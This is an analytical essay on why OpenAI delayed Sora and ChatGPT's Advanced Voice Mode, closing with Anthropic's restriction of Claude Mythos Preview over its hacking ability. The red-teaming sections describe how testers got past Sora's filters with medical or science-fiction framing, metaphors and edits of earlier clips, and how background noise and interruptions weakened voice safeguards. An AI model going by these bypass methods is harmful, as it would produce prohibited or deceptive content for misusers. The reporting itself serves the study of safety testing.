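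On its Sora page, OpenAI said that outside experts would attack the model and that the company would build a classifier to recognise Sora's videos. One filter would reject prompts asking for things like sexual content or a celebrity's likeness, and another would check the frames of each finished video. If OpenAI put Sora into a product, it planned to attach C2PA metadata, a record of origin stored in the file. It set no standard that these safeguards had to meet. It also admitted faults unrelated to misuse, such as a person biting a cookie without leaving a bite mark.

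According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora is slow enough to grab a snack*, Bloomberg reported before the end of the month that OpenAI was holding Sora back for two reasons. OpenAI wanted to avoid safety risks in a year with so many elections, and the model was not technically ready. Bloomberg had asked for videos from four prompts, but OpenAI made only two, saying its researchers were short of time. In one, a parrot turned into a monkey. Bill Peebles, one of the researchers, said a user could "definitely" get a snack while waiting for a video.

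In March Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told the Wall Street Journal that Sora was still "much, much more expensive" than DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, according to *Mira Murati admits election misinformation is a concern ahead of OpenAI's Sora* (Hetzner, 2024). She said OpenAI had concentrated on building the best capability it could and would only now start optimising it so that people could use it cheaply. When asked whether she would be comfortable releasing Sora before the US election in November, she answered that OpenAI would not release anything it did not "feel confident on when it comes to how it might affect global elections". Her answer set a vague condition for release but did not promise to wait until after the vote.

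Murati also said that Sora would "definitely" come out that year. But Tim Brooks of the research team told the YouTube reviewer Marques Brownlee in March that OpenAI had no timeline for turning Sora into a product, and that how to improve it was "kind of an open question", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's video AI Sora will not be released "anytime soon"*.

By early September OpenAI was giving a single reason again. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora is stuck in research limbo* reprinted its statement to CNBC that Sora was still in the research phase "due to conversations with policymakers". Around the same time, The Information reported that OpenAI was training a new version of Sora, which it hoped would make longer and better clips quickly. The report relied on one unnamed person who had spoken to OpenAI executives, but the launch of a new, faster model three months later makes it credible.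 OpenAI's statement to CNBC may have been true, but it left out a large part of the explanation, because if OpenAI was still training the model it meant to sell, it couldn't launch it however well the talks with policymakers went.

The fullest answer came on 31 October, when OpenAI executives took questions on Reddit. One user asked whether the delay was due to safety or to the computing power and time needed to run Sora. Kevin Weil, the chief product officer, replied that OpenAI needed to "perfect the model", get "safety/impersonation/other things right" and "scale compute", according to NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says new AI model is taking a while*. He accepted both of the user's explanations and added a third, the need to improve the model, without ranking them. His reply is stronger evidence than most executives' remarks because the question gave him an easy chance to blame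 safety alone.

Altman's remark in the same session that OpenAI faced "a lot of limitations and hard decisions" about computing power is weaker evidence. Márquez used it to explain Sora's delay in *OpenAI Is in Trouble Again as Initial Excitement Wanes for Sora*, but Altman was answering a question about GPT-5, the o1 reasoning model and video for Advanced Voice Mode, according to the exchange printed in AIwire's *Sam Altman Says No GPT-5 This Year in Reddit AMA* (2024). The remark does show that processors were scarce across the company that autumn, so any used for Sora had to be taken from other work.

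### Why video is expensive to generate

Like Voice Engine, Sora is a diffusion model, which generates output by removing noise over many steps. An image generator does this for one picture, but Sora does it for all the frames of a clip together, so that a person who walks behind a tree looks the same when they reappear. At 24 frames a second, a 20-second clip has 480 frames.

Sora works on a compressed version of the video made up of patches, each covering a small area for a short moment. It uses a transformer, the type of network behind the GPT models. A standard transformer compares every patch with every other patch, so making a clip three times as long triples the patches and multiplies the comparisons by nine. The network repeats these comparisons at each step of generating the video. Engineers can reduce this work, but OpenAI has not published enough detail to show how far Sora does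 this. The amount of computation still rises steeply with length and resolution.

Sora's usage figures give an idea of how much less computing power its trial needed than a launch. OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024) reports that more than 300 artists, designers and filmmakers made over 500,000 requests in nine months, or about 1,850 a day. If each request took ten minutes, about 13 would have been running at any moment. At launch, OpenAI allowed each Plus subscriber up to 50 videos a month. If a million subscribers (an illustrative figure) used their whole allowance, they would make about 1.7 million videos a day. At ten minutes each, roughly 11,600 would be running at once.

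### The model that shipped

Published figures for the February model's speed differ. The Decoder's *OpenAI's video AI Sora reportedly gets an upgrade* relays The Information's report that generating a clip took over ten minutes. Digital Trends' *OpenAI's Sora doesn't feel like the game-changer it was supposed to be* gives the same report's figure as up to ten minutes for a minute of video. Murati had said that a 20-second clip took a few minutes, according to McKay's *Mira Murati Provides Insight into OpenAI's Sora AI Video Tool*. These figures are roughly consistent if the wait grew in proportion to clip length. None includes the number of processors used, which affects the cost more than the waiting time does.

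Unusable clips multiplied the computing time Sora needed. The filmmaker Patrick Cederberg had to generate hundreds of clips to get one he could use, The Decoder reported, because styles, objects and characters changed from shot to shot. If "hundreds" means 200 and each took ten minutes, one usable clip needed about 33 hours of generation. Digital Trends reported that early versions also had trouble following the user's prompt. A more reliable model would therefore also have eased the shortage of processors.

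Sora Turbo, the version OpenAI launched on 9 December, differed from the February model in several ways that saved computing power. It was faster, and its longest clips were a third as long. The 50 monthly videos on the Plus plan were in 480p, which has about a fifth as many pixels per frame as 1080p. Even so, OpenAI wrote in its launch post that it was "still working to make the technology affordable for everyone". It closed sign-ups within a day, and Digital Trends reported that Ed Zitron, a technology commentator, had concluded that OpenAI could not afford to offer the generator to the public at all. A more modest reading is that OpenAI launched with the processors it could spare and underestimated demand.

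Sora's speed improved more than its accuracy in the ten months between preview and release. OpenAI warned at launch that Sora Turbo often produced unrealistic physics and struggled with complex actions. Brownlee found that a 20-second 1080p clip took several minutes to generate, and that a subject's front and rear legs swapped places. Another user posted a clip of a gymnast whose arms, legs and head changed position mid-tumble. OpenAI evidently did not require realistic movement before release.

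Unfinished work could still have delayed the launch in other ways. Early users had told the Sora team that they wanted more control than a text prompt gave them. The product had a storyboard for specifying what should happen at particular moments, and tools for extending, remixing and blending clips. OpenAI also had to make the faster model. OpenAI described the February 2024 version as "the GPT‑1 moment for video" when it launched Sora 2 in 2025, referring to the research model that came years before ChatGPT. This made the new product look good, but Sora's developers had already used the comparison in 2024, before there was a newer product to sell.

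### What the safety testers found

Red-teamers in nine countries tested more than 15,000 Sora generations between September and December 2024. They found that prompts with a medical or science-fiction setting could get sexual content past the safeguards, and OpenAI then added more safeguards. They also used metaphors to evade refusals. Sometimes they fed the most worrying clip they had obtained back into Sora's editing tools, which produced prohibited videos that no single prompt could. The tools could also turn harmless uploads into erotic, violent or deepfake videos, so OpenAI strengthened the filters.

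OpenAI published scores for some of those filters. In a test of about 200 requests for nudity or suggestive content, checks on the request stopped 97.25%. Adding checks on the finished video raised this to 97.59%, a gain of roughly one request, and about five still succeeded. The filter for deceptive election content caught 98% of the violations in a test of about 500 synthetic prompts, but about one in nine of the requests it flagged was not a violation. OpenAI designed these tests itself, so they are better evidence of what it checked than of how well the filters would stop determined users.

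OpenAI also built a classifier to stop people from animating pictures of real children. It recognised 1,555 of 1,589 realistic images of children. But it also flagged 323 of 1,050 cartoons and other fictitious images of children, which OpenAI meant to allow. OpenAI was evidently willing to frustrate some customers to catch more dangerous uploads.

The safety checks probably used little computing power compared with generating the videos. The child-safety filters examine two frames per second of finished video, or 40 frames of a 20-second clip, and the election filter examines one per second. OpenAI also runs some checks while the user is already waiting for the video. The filters are therefore unlikely to have caused the shortage of processors.

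#### Watermarks and uploads of people

OpenAI attached C2PA metadata to every Sora video and added an animated watermark by default. It also built a search tool that its investigators could use to check whether a video came from Sora. The tool served a similar purpose to the classifier OpenAI had promised in February, but outsiders could not use it.

Feedback from testers sometimes led OpenAI to loosen a safeguard. Artists said the visible watermark got in the way of their work, so the company let paying users download videos without one. Those files still contained the metadata, but anyone could make a copy without it by recording the screen.

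The strictest limit at launch restricted uploads of real people to a small pilot group, though artists had told OpenAI that they valued this tool. This was the clearest safety measure in the launch, because customers wanted the feature and a shortage of processors would hardly explain withholding it. It also weakens the case that impersonation, which Weil had named in October, delayed the whole product, because OpenAI launched everything else while it continued to work on that problem and could have made the same compromise earlier in the year.

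### The order of the work

In early 2024, OpenAI's testers worked with a Sora model that lacked the safeguards of a finished product. In the campaign that began that September, they tested the product itself, with safeguards at various stages of completion. OpenAI did not specify which model the product ran on then, and the company was reportedly still training the new model.

| Period in 2024 | Work on the model and product | Safety work |
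|---|---|---|
| February and March | Slow research model; Murati says optimisation is about to start | Red-teaming without product safeguards; artists get access |
| April to August | OpenAI works towards a cheaper, faster model | Artists continue to use Sora; OpenAI has described no red-teaming in these months |
| September | New version reportedly in training | Red-teaming of the product begins |
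| October | Weil lists the model and computing power as unfinished | Red-teaming continues; Weil lists safety as unfinished |
| November and December | OpenAI launches Sora Turbo on 9 December | Red-teaming continues into December |

Safety testing does not seem to have set the pace throughout. If OpenAI had been waiting only for its red-teamers, it would presumably have kept them busy from April to August. It did continue some safety work, collecting the artists' requests and using them to test its filters, but the largest testing campaign it has described started seven months after the preview.

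OpenAI had a good reason to start the final safety tests late. Red-teamers could not attack the remix and blend tools until a working version existed, and a faster model might have failed in different ways from the slow one. Sora therefore resembles the variant of the schedule example where the final safety tests have to wait for the faster model, so building the model and testing it both delay the launch.

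On that reading, the final tests could have delayed the release by at most about three months, from September to early December. The delay was shorter if engineers were still finishing Turbo then, as Weil's answer suggests. The tests may have caused no delay at all. If OpenAI was short of processors until December, it could have kept testing until then without holding up the release, and the public record would look the same.

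The three-month limit assumes that OpenAI would not have sold the slow February model. It might have sold it at a high price, perhaps to film studios, since a few hundred artists were already using the system. In that case, concern about misuse could have delayed the release by more than three months. But OpenAI had no obvious way to charge individuals such a price until December. It introduced its $200-a-month Pro plan the week before Sora's launch, according to The Information, and gave Pro subscribers ten times the Plus allowance.

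The Decoder suggested that legal trouble may also have delayed Sora. Murati told the Wall Street Journal that she was "actually not sure" whether OpenAI had trained Sora on YouTube videos, and YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, warned the company about the possibility. OpenAI never gave legal trouble as a reason for the delay, and there is no direct evidence that it changed the release date.

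### Rivals and the testers' protest

By the summer of 2024, the public could generate video with other companies' tools while OpenAI withheld Sora. The American start-up Runway had released its tool in 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Google and Runway race to generate AI video* (2025), and brought out two new models in 2024. Luma, also American, opened its generator in June. In China, Kling, Vidu, Jimeng and MiniMax appeared within months of the Sora preview. Withholding Sora could still have limited harm if it was much more convincing than these tools. The Decoder judged in September that Runway's models did not yet match what OpenAI had demonstrated.

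Larger companies were slower than the start-ups to release video models. Google showed its Veo model in May but initially gave access to only a few creators. Meta announced Movie Gen and planned to put it on Instagram in 2025, according to *Generative Video Takes Off*. These companies had more processors than the start-ups, but they also had more products competing for that capacity and reputations to protect, so their delays are consistent with both the capacity and the safety explanations.

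OpenAI launched Sora only in December, by which time, The Information wrote, Chinese apps had "taken advantage of OpenAI's slowness". If OpenAI had been holding back a finished product for publicity, the arrival of Kling and other rivals would have given it a strong reason to release it sooner.

The preview still brought some of the benefits that economists attribute to early announcements. Investors told The Information that the demonstrations "cast a worrying shadow" over video start-ups that had raised hundreds of millions of dollars. Futurism reported that the filmmaker Tyler Perry paused an $800 million expansion of his studio after seeing the demonstrations. OpenAI kept attention on Sora by posting more clips in March, and it later met film studios and talent agencies and gave artists access for a gallery exhibition in New York. But by September the start-ups' investors seemed less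 worried, because OpenAI still had not released Sora.

Some of the testers objected to being part of this publicity. In late November a group of them used their access to put Sora on a public web page, where anyone could generate videos for about three hours before OpenAI suspended access. They complained that they were working unpaid for a company worth $150 billion and said OpenAI was using them for "art washing", to persuade people that Sora was a useful tool for artists. They also said OpenAI had to approve everything they made with it.

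The approval rule supports the artists' complaint, because it meant the public saw mostly work that OpenAI was happy to show. But the artists' requests also improved OpenAI's filters, so the programme had a safety purpose too. The protest showed that strangers could use Sora about two weeks before its launch, though three hours of use is not evidence that OpenAI could have served paying customers.

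### The election

OpenAI launched Sora 34 days after the US election of 5 November, which is consistent with the concern that Bloomberg and Murati had described. Outsiders had shared that concern from the start. In February 2024, the Gulf News opinion column *Sora, OpenAI's spectacular new video tool, has taken the world by storm* noted that six months of testing, as with GPT-4, would mean an August release, and urged OpenAI to consider waiting because of the election.

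The election probably didn't set the launch date. Five days before it, Weil still listed the model and computing power as unfinished and did not mention the election, though his "other things" may have included it. If the election had been the last obstacle, OpenAI could have launched on 6 November. It may still have discouraged the company from releasing a rougher version in the summer or early autumn. Marketing better explains the exact day, since Sora was part of "12 Days of OpenAI", a series of launches that December.

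### Sora 2 and the closure

In September 2025 OpenAI released an app whose selling point was a feature it had previously restricted. In *Sora 2*, Altman praised this "cameo" feature, which let users put themselves and their friends into videos made by the new Sora 2 model. He mentioned protections against deepfakes and admitted to "some trepidation" about bullying and about how addictive the service might become. Field (2026), in *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator*, reports that when the app closed in 2026, civil society groups complained that there was no redress for the harm it had done.

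OpenAI relaxed its limit on uploading footage of people nine months later, with a different product and under more competition, which is weak evidence that its caution in 2024 was insincere. It had said at the 2024 launch that it would let more people upload footage of themselves and others as its protections against deepfakes improved. The cameo feature also relied on people supplying their own faces, which is safer than accepting any photograph of a stranger.

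OpenAI closed the December 2024 version of Sora to US users on 13 March 2026, according to *Sora 1 Sunset for US users on March 13, 2026*, and announced on 24 March that it would close Sora altogether. The web and app versions ended on 26 April, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gave 24 September as the end date for the API. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that OpenAI wanted to narrow its focus as competition from Anthropic and Google increased, and that Sora was using a significant amount of computing power. OpenAI described the change as a "disciplined focus on where we apply that compute", in a statement quoted in Tech Newsday's *OpenAI cuts Sora with $1M-a-day costs to free up resources* (2026).

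Estimates of Sora's cost differ widely. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* relays a Wall Street Journal report that Sora was losing about $1 million a day, while its daily users had fallen from a peak of around a million to less than half that. *Why Sora failed*, by the investment research firm Sacra, puts the cost of generating video at $15 million a day, or about $1.30 per ten-second clip.

Sacra's total looks too high. It implies about 11.5 million clips a day, but a million users who each used the full free allowance of roughly five clips would make only five million. Paying subscribers could make more, though probably not enough to close the gap. At Sacra's price per clip, $1 million would pay for about 770,000 clips, a plausible number for several hundred thousand users. The two figures also measure different things, because a loss is cost minus revenue.

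The closure makes it more plausible that a shortage of computing power held Sora back in 2024. Video was still expensive more than a year after the launch, and OpenAI reportedly moved Sora's processors to a new AI model before it announced the closure. The comparison is imperfect, though, because Sora 2 also generated sound and OpenAI gave its clips away free, whereas in 2024 it sold them to subscribers with a monthly quota. Falling demand also contributed to the closure, while in December 2024 OpenAI had to turn new users away.

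Outsiders cannot tell whether the engineers or the red-teamers finished last, because OpenAI has not published when Sora Turbo was ready to ship or when the company had enough processors to run it.

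## The late arrival of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode

OpenAI's staff gave different reasons for Sora's delay from month to month, whereas the company gave three reasons for delaying Advanced Voice Mode in a single statement. It had released the same model's text capabilities on the day it announced the voice feature, so outsiders can ask what audio needed before release that text did not.

### One model instead of three

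ChatGPT's old Voice Mode was a chain of three models, and the one that wrote the reply, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, received the user's words only as text. Because OpenAI trained GPT-4o as a single network, it could detect a speaker's tone and produce laughter or singing in its answer.

Using one model shortened the wait, but ChatGPT still had to detect when the user had finished speaking before the large model could start on an answer. Waiting too long made the conversation sluggish, while responding too soon cut the user off. OpenAI removed this step only in GPT-Live, a later system that listens and speaks at the same time.

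The internet connection matters too. Zhang and McDonald (2026) explain in *How OpenAI delivers low-latency voice AI at scale* that people immediately hear network trouble as awkward pauses and clipped interruptions. By then OpenAI had more than 900 million weekly users worldwide, and it wanted each of them to be able to speak as soon as a session began.

A service that must answer immediately also needs more spare servers. Suppose each server can handle ten conversations, and the service usually has 1,000 people talking to it but sometimes has 1,500 for a few seconds. A text service can manage with slightly more than 100 servers, because a written answer can start three seconds late. A voice service needs 150, and a third of them are idle most of the time.

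### Risks that the old chain avoided

The old design had some safety advantages, probably by accident. The model that produced the speech never received the user's audio, so it could not copy the user's voice. The model that wrote the reply received only a transcript, so it could not recognise people or judge them by how they sounded. Each reply was also written as text before it was spoken, so a text filter could check it first.

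OpenAI's GPT-4o system card describes rare cases in which the model imitated the user's voice without being asked. In one recording, the model shouts "No!" and then continues the sentence in a voice like the red-teamer's. OpenAI linked some of these cases to very short, often inaudible messages, which users produce by coughing or by talking in a noisy place such as a car. This probably happens because a model trained to continue a conversation sometimes continues the user's side instead of its own.

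Filtering is also harder. If the developer holds back two seconds of speech to check it, the user waits about 2.3 seconds for an answer instead of 0.3, close to the old mode's 2.8. OpenAI instead ran its checks while the model was speaking and cut off the output if they detected a problem. It also ran its existing text filter on transcripts of the conversation, which do not capture everything in the audio. OpenAI acknowledged that its measures against erotic and violent speech were not designed for sounds such as moans, screams or gunshots, though it had some evidence that the model refused to make sound effects.

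### From "the coming weeks" to December

On 13 May 2024 OpenAI wrote that it would spend the "upcoming weeks and months" on the technical infrastructure, usability and safety that audio required. It promised that in the coming weeks some Plus subscribers would get the new Voice Mode and a few trusted partners would get audio and video in the API. The Mac app it launched that day came with the old Voice Mode, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4o and more tools to ChatGPT free users*. Willison recorded that three days later the company added a notice to its iPhone app, which appeared when users first tapped the voice icon and said the new mode was still to come.

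On 25 June OpenAI postponed the first small release, planned for the end of that month. It said in a statement printed by 9to5Google that it needed another month "to reach our bar to launch". It was improving the model's ability to detect and refuse certain content, improving the user experience, and preparing its infrastructure to serve millions of people in real time. It planned to give all Plus users access in the fall, depending on meeting a "high safety and reliability bar". OpenAI gave no measurable level for either safety or reliability, which were two of its reasons for the delay.

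Much of the press reduced the three reasons to one. VentureBeat gave the refusal work as the reason, though it also printed the whole statement. BNN Bloomberg quoted all three reasons, but its article's URL attributes the delay to "safety issues". Futurism dismissed user experience and infrastructure as "boilerplate" and concluded that Voice Mode might be prone to bad behaviour. But OpenAI had listed the same three tasks in May, before it missed any date, so it did not invent the user experience and infrastructure work as an excuse in June.

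The first users got the new mode on 30 July. OpenAI emailed them instructions and added more people on a rolling basis, according to iClarified's *OpenAI Starts Rolling Out 'Advanced Voice Mode' to ChatGPT Plus Users* (2024). The company had estimated that it needed one more month and took about that long, which suggests that by late June it knew fairly well what was left to do. Plus and Team subscribers in most countries had access by late September, but those in the EU got it in October. OpenAI began adding video and screen sharing in December.

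### Four rounds of testing

OpenAI published the system card on 8 August, nine days after the first users got access. OpenAI reported using more than 100 external red-teamers, who came from 29 countries and spoke 45 languages between them. They worked in four phases from early March to late June 2024.

| Phase | Red-teamers | What they tested | How they used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Early versions still in development | Single exchanges, through an internal tool |
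| 2 | 30 | Versions with early safeguards | Single exchanges and longer conversations, through an internal tool |
| 3 | 65 | Later versions with improved safeguards | Longer conversations, through an internal tool |
| 4 | 65 | Final candidates for release | Live conversations in Advanced Voice Mode on an iPhone |

The four phases add up to 170 places, so some people must have taken part more than once. OpenAI did not give dates for the individual phases, but it announced on 13 May that it had already used more than 70 outside experts. The first two phases had only 40 places, so phase 3 had probably begun by then if the phases ran in order.

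External red-teaming ended at about the time OpenAI had planned to let in its first users, so OpenAI may have spent the extra month of July fixing problems the testers had found. Its June remark about refusing certain content is consistent with this, but the company has not published a list of the changes it made that month.

#### The voice classifier

To stop the model from imitating people, OpenAI trained it to use only preset voices that the company had made with voice actors. It also built a classifier that checks the voice as the model speaks and ends the conversation if it differs from the chosen one. In OpenAI's own tests, the classifier caught every meaningful deviation. Its precision, the share of its alarms that were correct, was 96% in English and 95% in a sample of other languages.

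Estimating how often the classifier would wrongly interrupt users requires knowing the mix of conversations in the test, which OpenAI did not publish. If half the test conversations contained a wrong voice, a precision of 96% means that the classifier also stopped about one in 24 of the conversations without one. At that rate, if the model used a wrong voice in one conversation out of 1,000, the classifier would catch it and wrongly end about 42 others. In a footnote, OpenAI called the unnecessary disconnections "a product quality and usability issue".

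#### Refusals

OpenAI also trained the model not to identify people by their voices, except when they recite a famous quotation. An early version refused correctly 83% of the time, and the released version 98%. When asked about a speaker's traits, the model had to refuse to guess at those like intelligence and hedge its answers about those like accent. Its rate of correct responses to these questions rose from 60% to 84%.

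ChatGPT's training to refuse requests in text mostly carried over to speech. Two editions of the card, both dated 8 August, give different scores, but in both, speech was within two percentage points of text. The model avoided unsafe answers 99% of the time in text and 100% in audio in the web edition, and 95% and 93% in the other.

These scores probably make the model look slightly better than it is. OpenAI made many of the spoken test questions by feeding written ones to Voice Engine, and it acknowledged that synthetic speech might not represent background noise or people talking over each other. Its testers found that noise, echoes and interruptions, among other things, weakened the safeguards.

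OpenAI also tested whether the model's voice could change political opinions, in a survey of more than 3,800 people in US states without a close Senate race. The model's audio clips shifted opinions 78% as much as clips made by people, and its conversations shifted them 65% as much as conversations with people. OpenAI rated the risk from the voice as low. The survey included a follow-up a week later, so it may have taken up part of the delay, but OpenAI did not say when the survey took place.

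### What could have been ready in May

OpenAI had started work on most of these safeguards when it announced GPT-4o on 13 May. It said then that it had already created new safety systems for voice output and would launch with preset voices only. The table gives a judgement on each safeguard.

| Safeguard | What it needed | Ready by mid-May? |
|---|---|---|
| Preset voices only | Training, plus the voice classifier | Probably, with a rougher classifier |
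| Text filter on transcripts | An existing filter and transcription, which the old Voice Mode already used | Yes |
| Refusing requests that ChatGPT refuses in writing | Mostly the training OpenAI had done for text | Largely |
| Refusing to identify or judge speakers | New training on audio | Perhaps not to the August standard |
| No singing | An instruction to the model | Yes |
| Red-teaming of the live app | A working app and a nearly final model | No |

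OpenAI had built filters to detect and block music, but while that work was unfinished, it also instructed the model not to sing at all for the first group of users. It could have used similarly blunt measures in May for some of the other risks, such as blocking every question about who was speaking, though this would have made the product worse.

OpenAI released Advanced Voice Mode before every risk was under control. When it published the GPT-4o system card, its measures against background noise and other known weaknesses were still immature or under development. Red-teamers could get the model to repeat conspiracy theories aloud, and some early users had talked to it as if to a friend, with remarks such as "This is our last day together." OpenAI thought such attachment needed study over longer periods and among more varied users, and it could hardly do that without releasing the product.

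Testing the live app was therefore the safety work least likely to have been ready in May. Like the red-teaming of Sora's editing tools, it could start only when the product team had something to test.

### The half that launched on time

GPT-4o's text abilities and its ability to read images reached ChatGPT users on the day of the announcement, and developers could buy both through the API at half the price of the previous model. OpenAI evidently had enough computers to run GPT-4o for a large number of people and considered it safe enough to release in writing. So the causes of the delay must be specific to audio. (OpenAI also withheld the model's ability to make images, which the June statement did not mention.)

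Tests for catastrophic risks cannot have delayed the audio for long. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for such risks, required it to test whether GPT-4o could help with biological weapons and hacking, among other things. But OpenAI finished those tests before the text release, and it later found that voice did not meaningfully increase these risks.

The comparison is less useful for telling whether safety, capacity or polish explains the delay. When OpenAI withheld voice cloning, it was already selling generated speech that cost about as much to produce. Live conversation is riskier than text, but it also takes more computing power and more product work. The audio cut out repeatedly during the May demonstration. According to Fortune, the model also surprised the audience by telling a researcher, in a flirtatious-sounding voice, "Wow, that's quite the outfit you've got on." That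 remark could count as a sign of an unfinished product, a safety problem or an embarrassment for the company.

OpenAI managed demand for text by limiting messages, with Plus subscribers allowed up to five times as many as free users. With voice, it initially limited the number of people who had access. A small first group reduces the load on servers, but it also limits how many people can find a flaw before the company knows about it, so it is consistent with concerns about either capacity or safety.

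#### The compressed safety tests

In July 2024 a Washington Post report, reprinted by the Sun Journal, described how OpenAI had met the May date. Three unnamed people said that members of the safety team had felt pressure to rush the Preparedness tests, which took a single week. One of the three said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI had invited staff to a party for the model before the testing began.

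A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, also unnamed, gave a milder account. He said a week was enough for the tests, though the timing had been "squeezed". In April he had agreed with Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and other leaders that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. He also said the company was rethinking the process. Lindsey Held, a spokesperson, denied that OpenAI had cut corners and said it had held back some multimedia features "initially to continue our safety work".

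The report is good evidence that OpenAI's leaders set the date for the text release first and scheduled the safety tests to fit it. Both sides agreed that the tests took little time, though they disagreed about whether the tests were adequate. This makes it harder to assume that OpenAI always waits until its safety staff are satisfied. The report is weaker evidence about audio, because the rushed tests covered catastrophic risks, while the red-teaming of speech had begun in March.

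Held's reply may also explain how OpenAI kept to the May date. Leaving out audio, which carried the most new risks, gave the company more time to work on it. But Held cited only safety, although OpenAI had also cited infrastructure and usability in both May and June. She had an obvious reason to mention only safety, since she was answering an accusation about it.

### The dispute over Sky

The old Voice Mode had five voices, including one called Sky. After the May demonstration, many people thought Sky sounded like Scarlett Johansson, who had voiced an AI assistant in the film *Her*. Johansson, who had declined an earlier request from OpenAI to provide a voice, said she was "shocked, angered and in disbelief", according to Xataka On.

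OpenAI replied that Sky's voice belonged to a different actress, whom it could not name for privacy reasons. According to Fortune (2024), Altman said that the company had cast the actress before any outreach to Johansson and had paused the voice out of respect for Johansson. OpenAI later added more dates to *How the voices for ChatGPT were chosen* (2024), including the date Altman first approached Johansson.

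Legal trouble over the Sky voice is a possible but unconvincing cause of the delay. OpenAI withdrew Sky within about a week of the demonstration and kept the old Voice Mode running with the remaining voices, so it could have launched Advanced Voice Mode without Sky in June. The first users of Advanced Voice Mode could choose from four preset voices, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI begins alpha testing new AI voice feature for ChatGPT Plus*. The dispute did not cause this restriction to preset voices either, because OpenAI had already announced it on 13 May.

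The dispute may still have made OpenAI more careful. After a public argument about a voice that resembled a celebrity's, a recording of ChatGPT imitating one of its users would have been particularly damaging. That risk could have given the company a reason to spend longer on the voice classifier, and the extra work would have looked to outsiders like any other safety work.

### A demonstration the day before Google's

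OpenAI showed the new voice one day before Google's annual developer conference, as Axios' *OpenAI debuts new model with enhanced real-time voice abilities* (2024) noted. Google announced two competing assistants at the conference, Gemini Live and Project Astra, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI GPT-4o*. 9to5Google thought that OpenAI had drawn some attention away from Google.

Rivalry is a plausible reason for OpenAI to have shown a feature it knew would need weeks or months more work, though the date alone doesn't prove that the company wanted to upstage Google. Rivalry doesn't explain what was still unfinished in July.

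OpenAI is unlikely to have delayed the feature to create scarcity, because it had promised it within weeks and then publicly missed its own target. VentureBeat described the postponement as a blow to OpenAI as it tried to fend off rivals.

### Dividing the delay among three reasons

OpenAI's June statement does not show how much of the delay each reason caused. The company could have used the same wording no matter which of the three tasks was going to finish last. The order of the reasons is weak evidence of their importance, since OpenAI introduced the refusal work with "for example".

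The reasons for the delay are easier to judge separately at each step of the rollout. Preparing infrastructure for millions of people is a weak explanation for the wait through July, because only a small group was due to get access then, unless OpenAI wanted that group to test the infrastructure. Work on refusals and user experience is more likely to have set the 30 July date.

Capacity better explains the next two months. By then OpenAI considered the model safe enough for some customers and was gradually adding more. It also said it would expand access based on what it learned from the first group, so caution and continued work on the product may have slowed the rollout as well.

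Safety seems to be the weakest explanation for the delay in video and screen sharing. Red-teamers used video in the final phase of testing, which ended in June, but the features did not reach users until December. In October, Altman spoke about limited computing power in response to a question that included video for Advanced Voice Mode. OpenAI may have done more safety work on video in the meantime, because the system card includes few measurements of it.

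Even OpenAI's internal schedule might not show whether the delay was for safety or user experience. The classifier that stops ChatGPT from imitating its users' voices also ends some conversations by mistake. If OpenAI's engineers spent part of July reducing those mistakes, that work could equally be classed as either.

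## Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra, restricted over hacking ability

Outsiders had no way to check when Advanced Voice Mode met OpenAI's "high safety and reliability bar". In 2026, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra because of how well the models could hack. By then, both companies had written down which capabilities they considered dangerous, and government institutes in Britain and the United States were testing models, which should make a stated safety reason easier to check.

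### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 in *Project Glasswing* (2026) and said there that it did not plan to make the model generally available. The model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and attackers could use the same skill to break in. In the model's *System Card* (2026), Anthropic attributed its decision "largely" to these abilities. Anthropic's staff had been using the model since 24 February.

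Anthropic gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. They could use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million of free use, after which they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

Anthropic let only trusted partners use Mythos Preview's hacking abilities, as OpenAI had done with voice cloning. But ordinary customers could not use the model for harmless tasks either, because Anthropic did not yet have a filter it trusted to separate harmless uses from risky ones.

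### A decision outside the written policy

Anthropic's decision to withhold Claude Mythos Preview "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements", according to a footnote in the model's system card. The policy is Anthropic's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Under it, the company has to address whether a model has crossed any of the policy's thresholds and how the model changes Anthropic's overall assessment of risk. In the system card, Anthropic applied the policy to chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models (ones that act against people's intentions) and the automation of research, and concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. It dealt with hacking separately.

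The policy apparently left Anthropic free to sell Mythos Preview, and the company withheld it on a separate judgement. Anthropic's concern is more believable because it gave up sales that its own rules allowed, but the decision is harder to check because outsiders have no written test to compare it with.

The written thresholds are also less firm than they look. One covers models that can "significantly help" expert teams make new chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic acknowledged that, read very literally, this already applied to Mythos Preview and many other models, simply because they make people more productive. Anthropic decided, reasonably but only after seeing this result, that the threshold did not mean help of that kind, and said it would probably revise the wording.

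Written rules let outsiders identify when a company has broken its own procedures. When Anthropic releases a much more capable model, its policy requires it to publish a discussion of how the model affects its assessment of risk. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that the company failed to meet this requirement. The company published its discussion with the April announcement, but by its own account many partners had already been using the model for several weeks.

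### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

In April Anthropic said that before selling models of this strength to everyone, it needed safeguards that would detect and block their most dangerous outputs. It did not say how reliable the safeguards had to be, but it said it would next try them on a weaker model. That model was Claude Opus 4.7, whose hacking abilities Anthropic had also reduced, ITPro reported.

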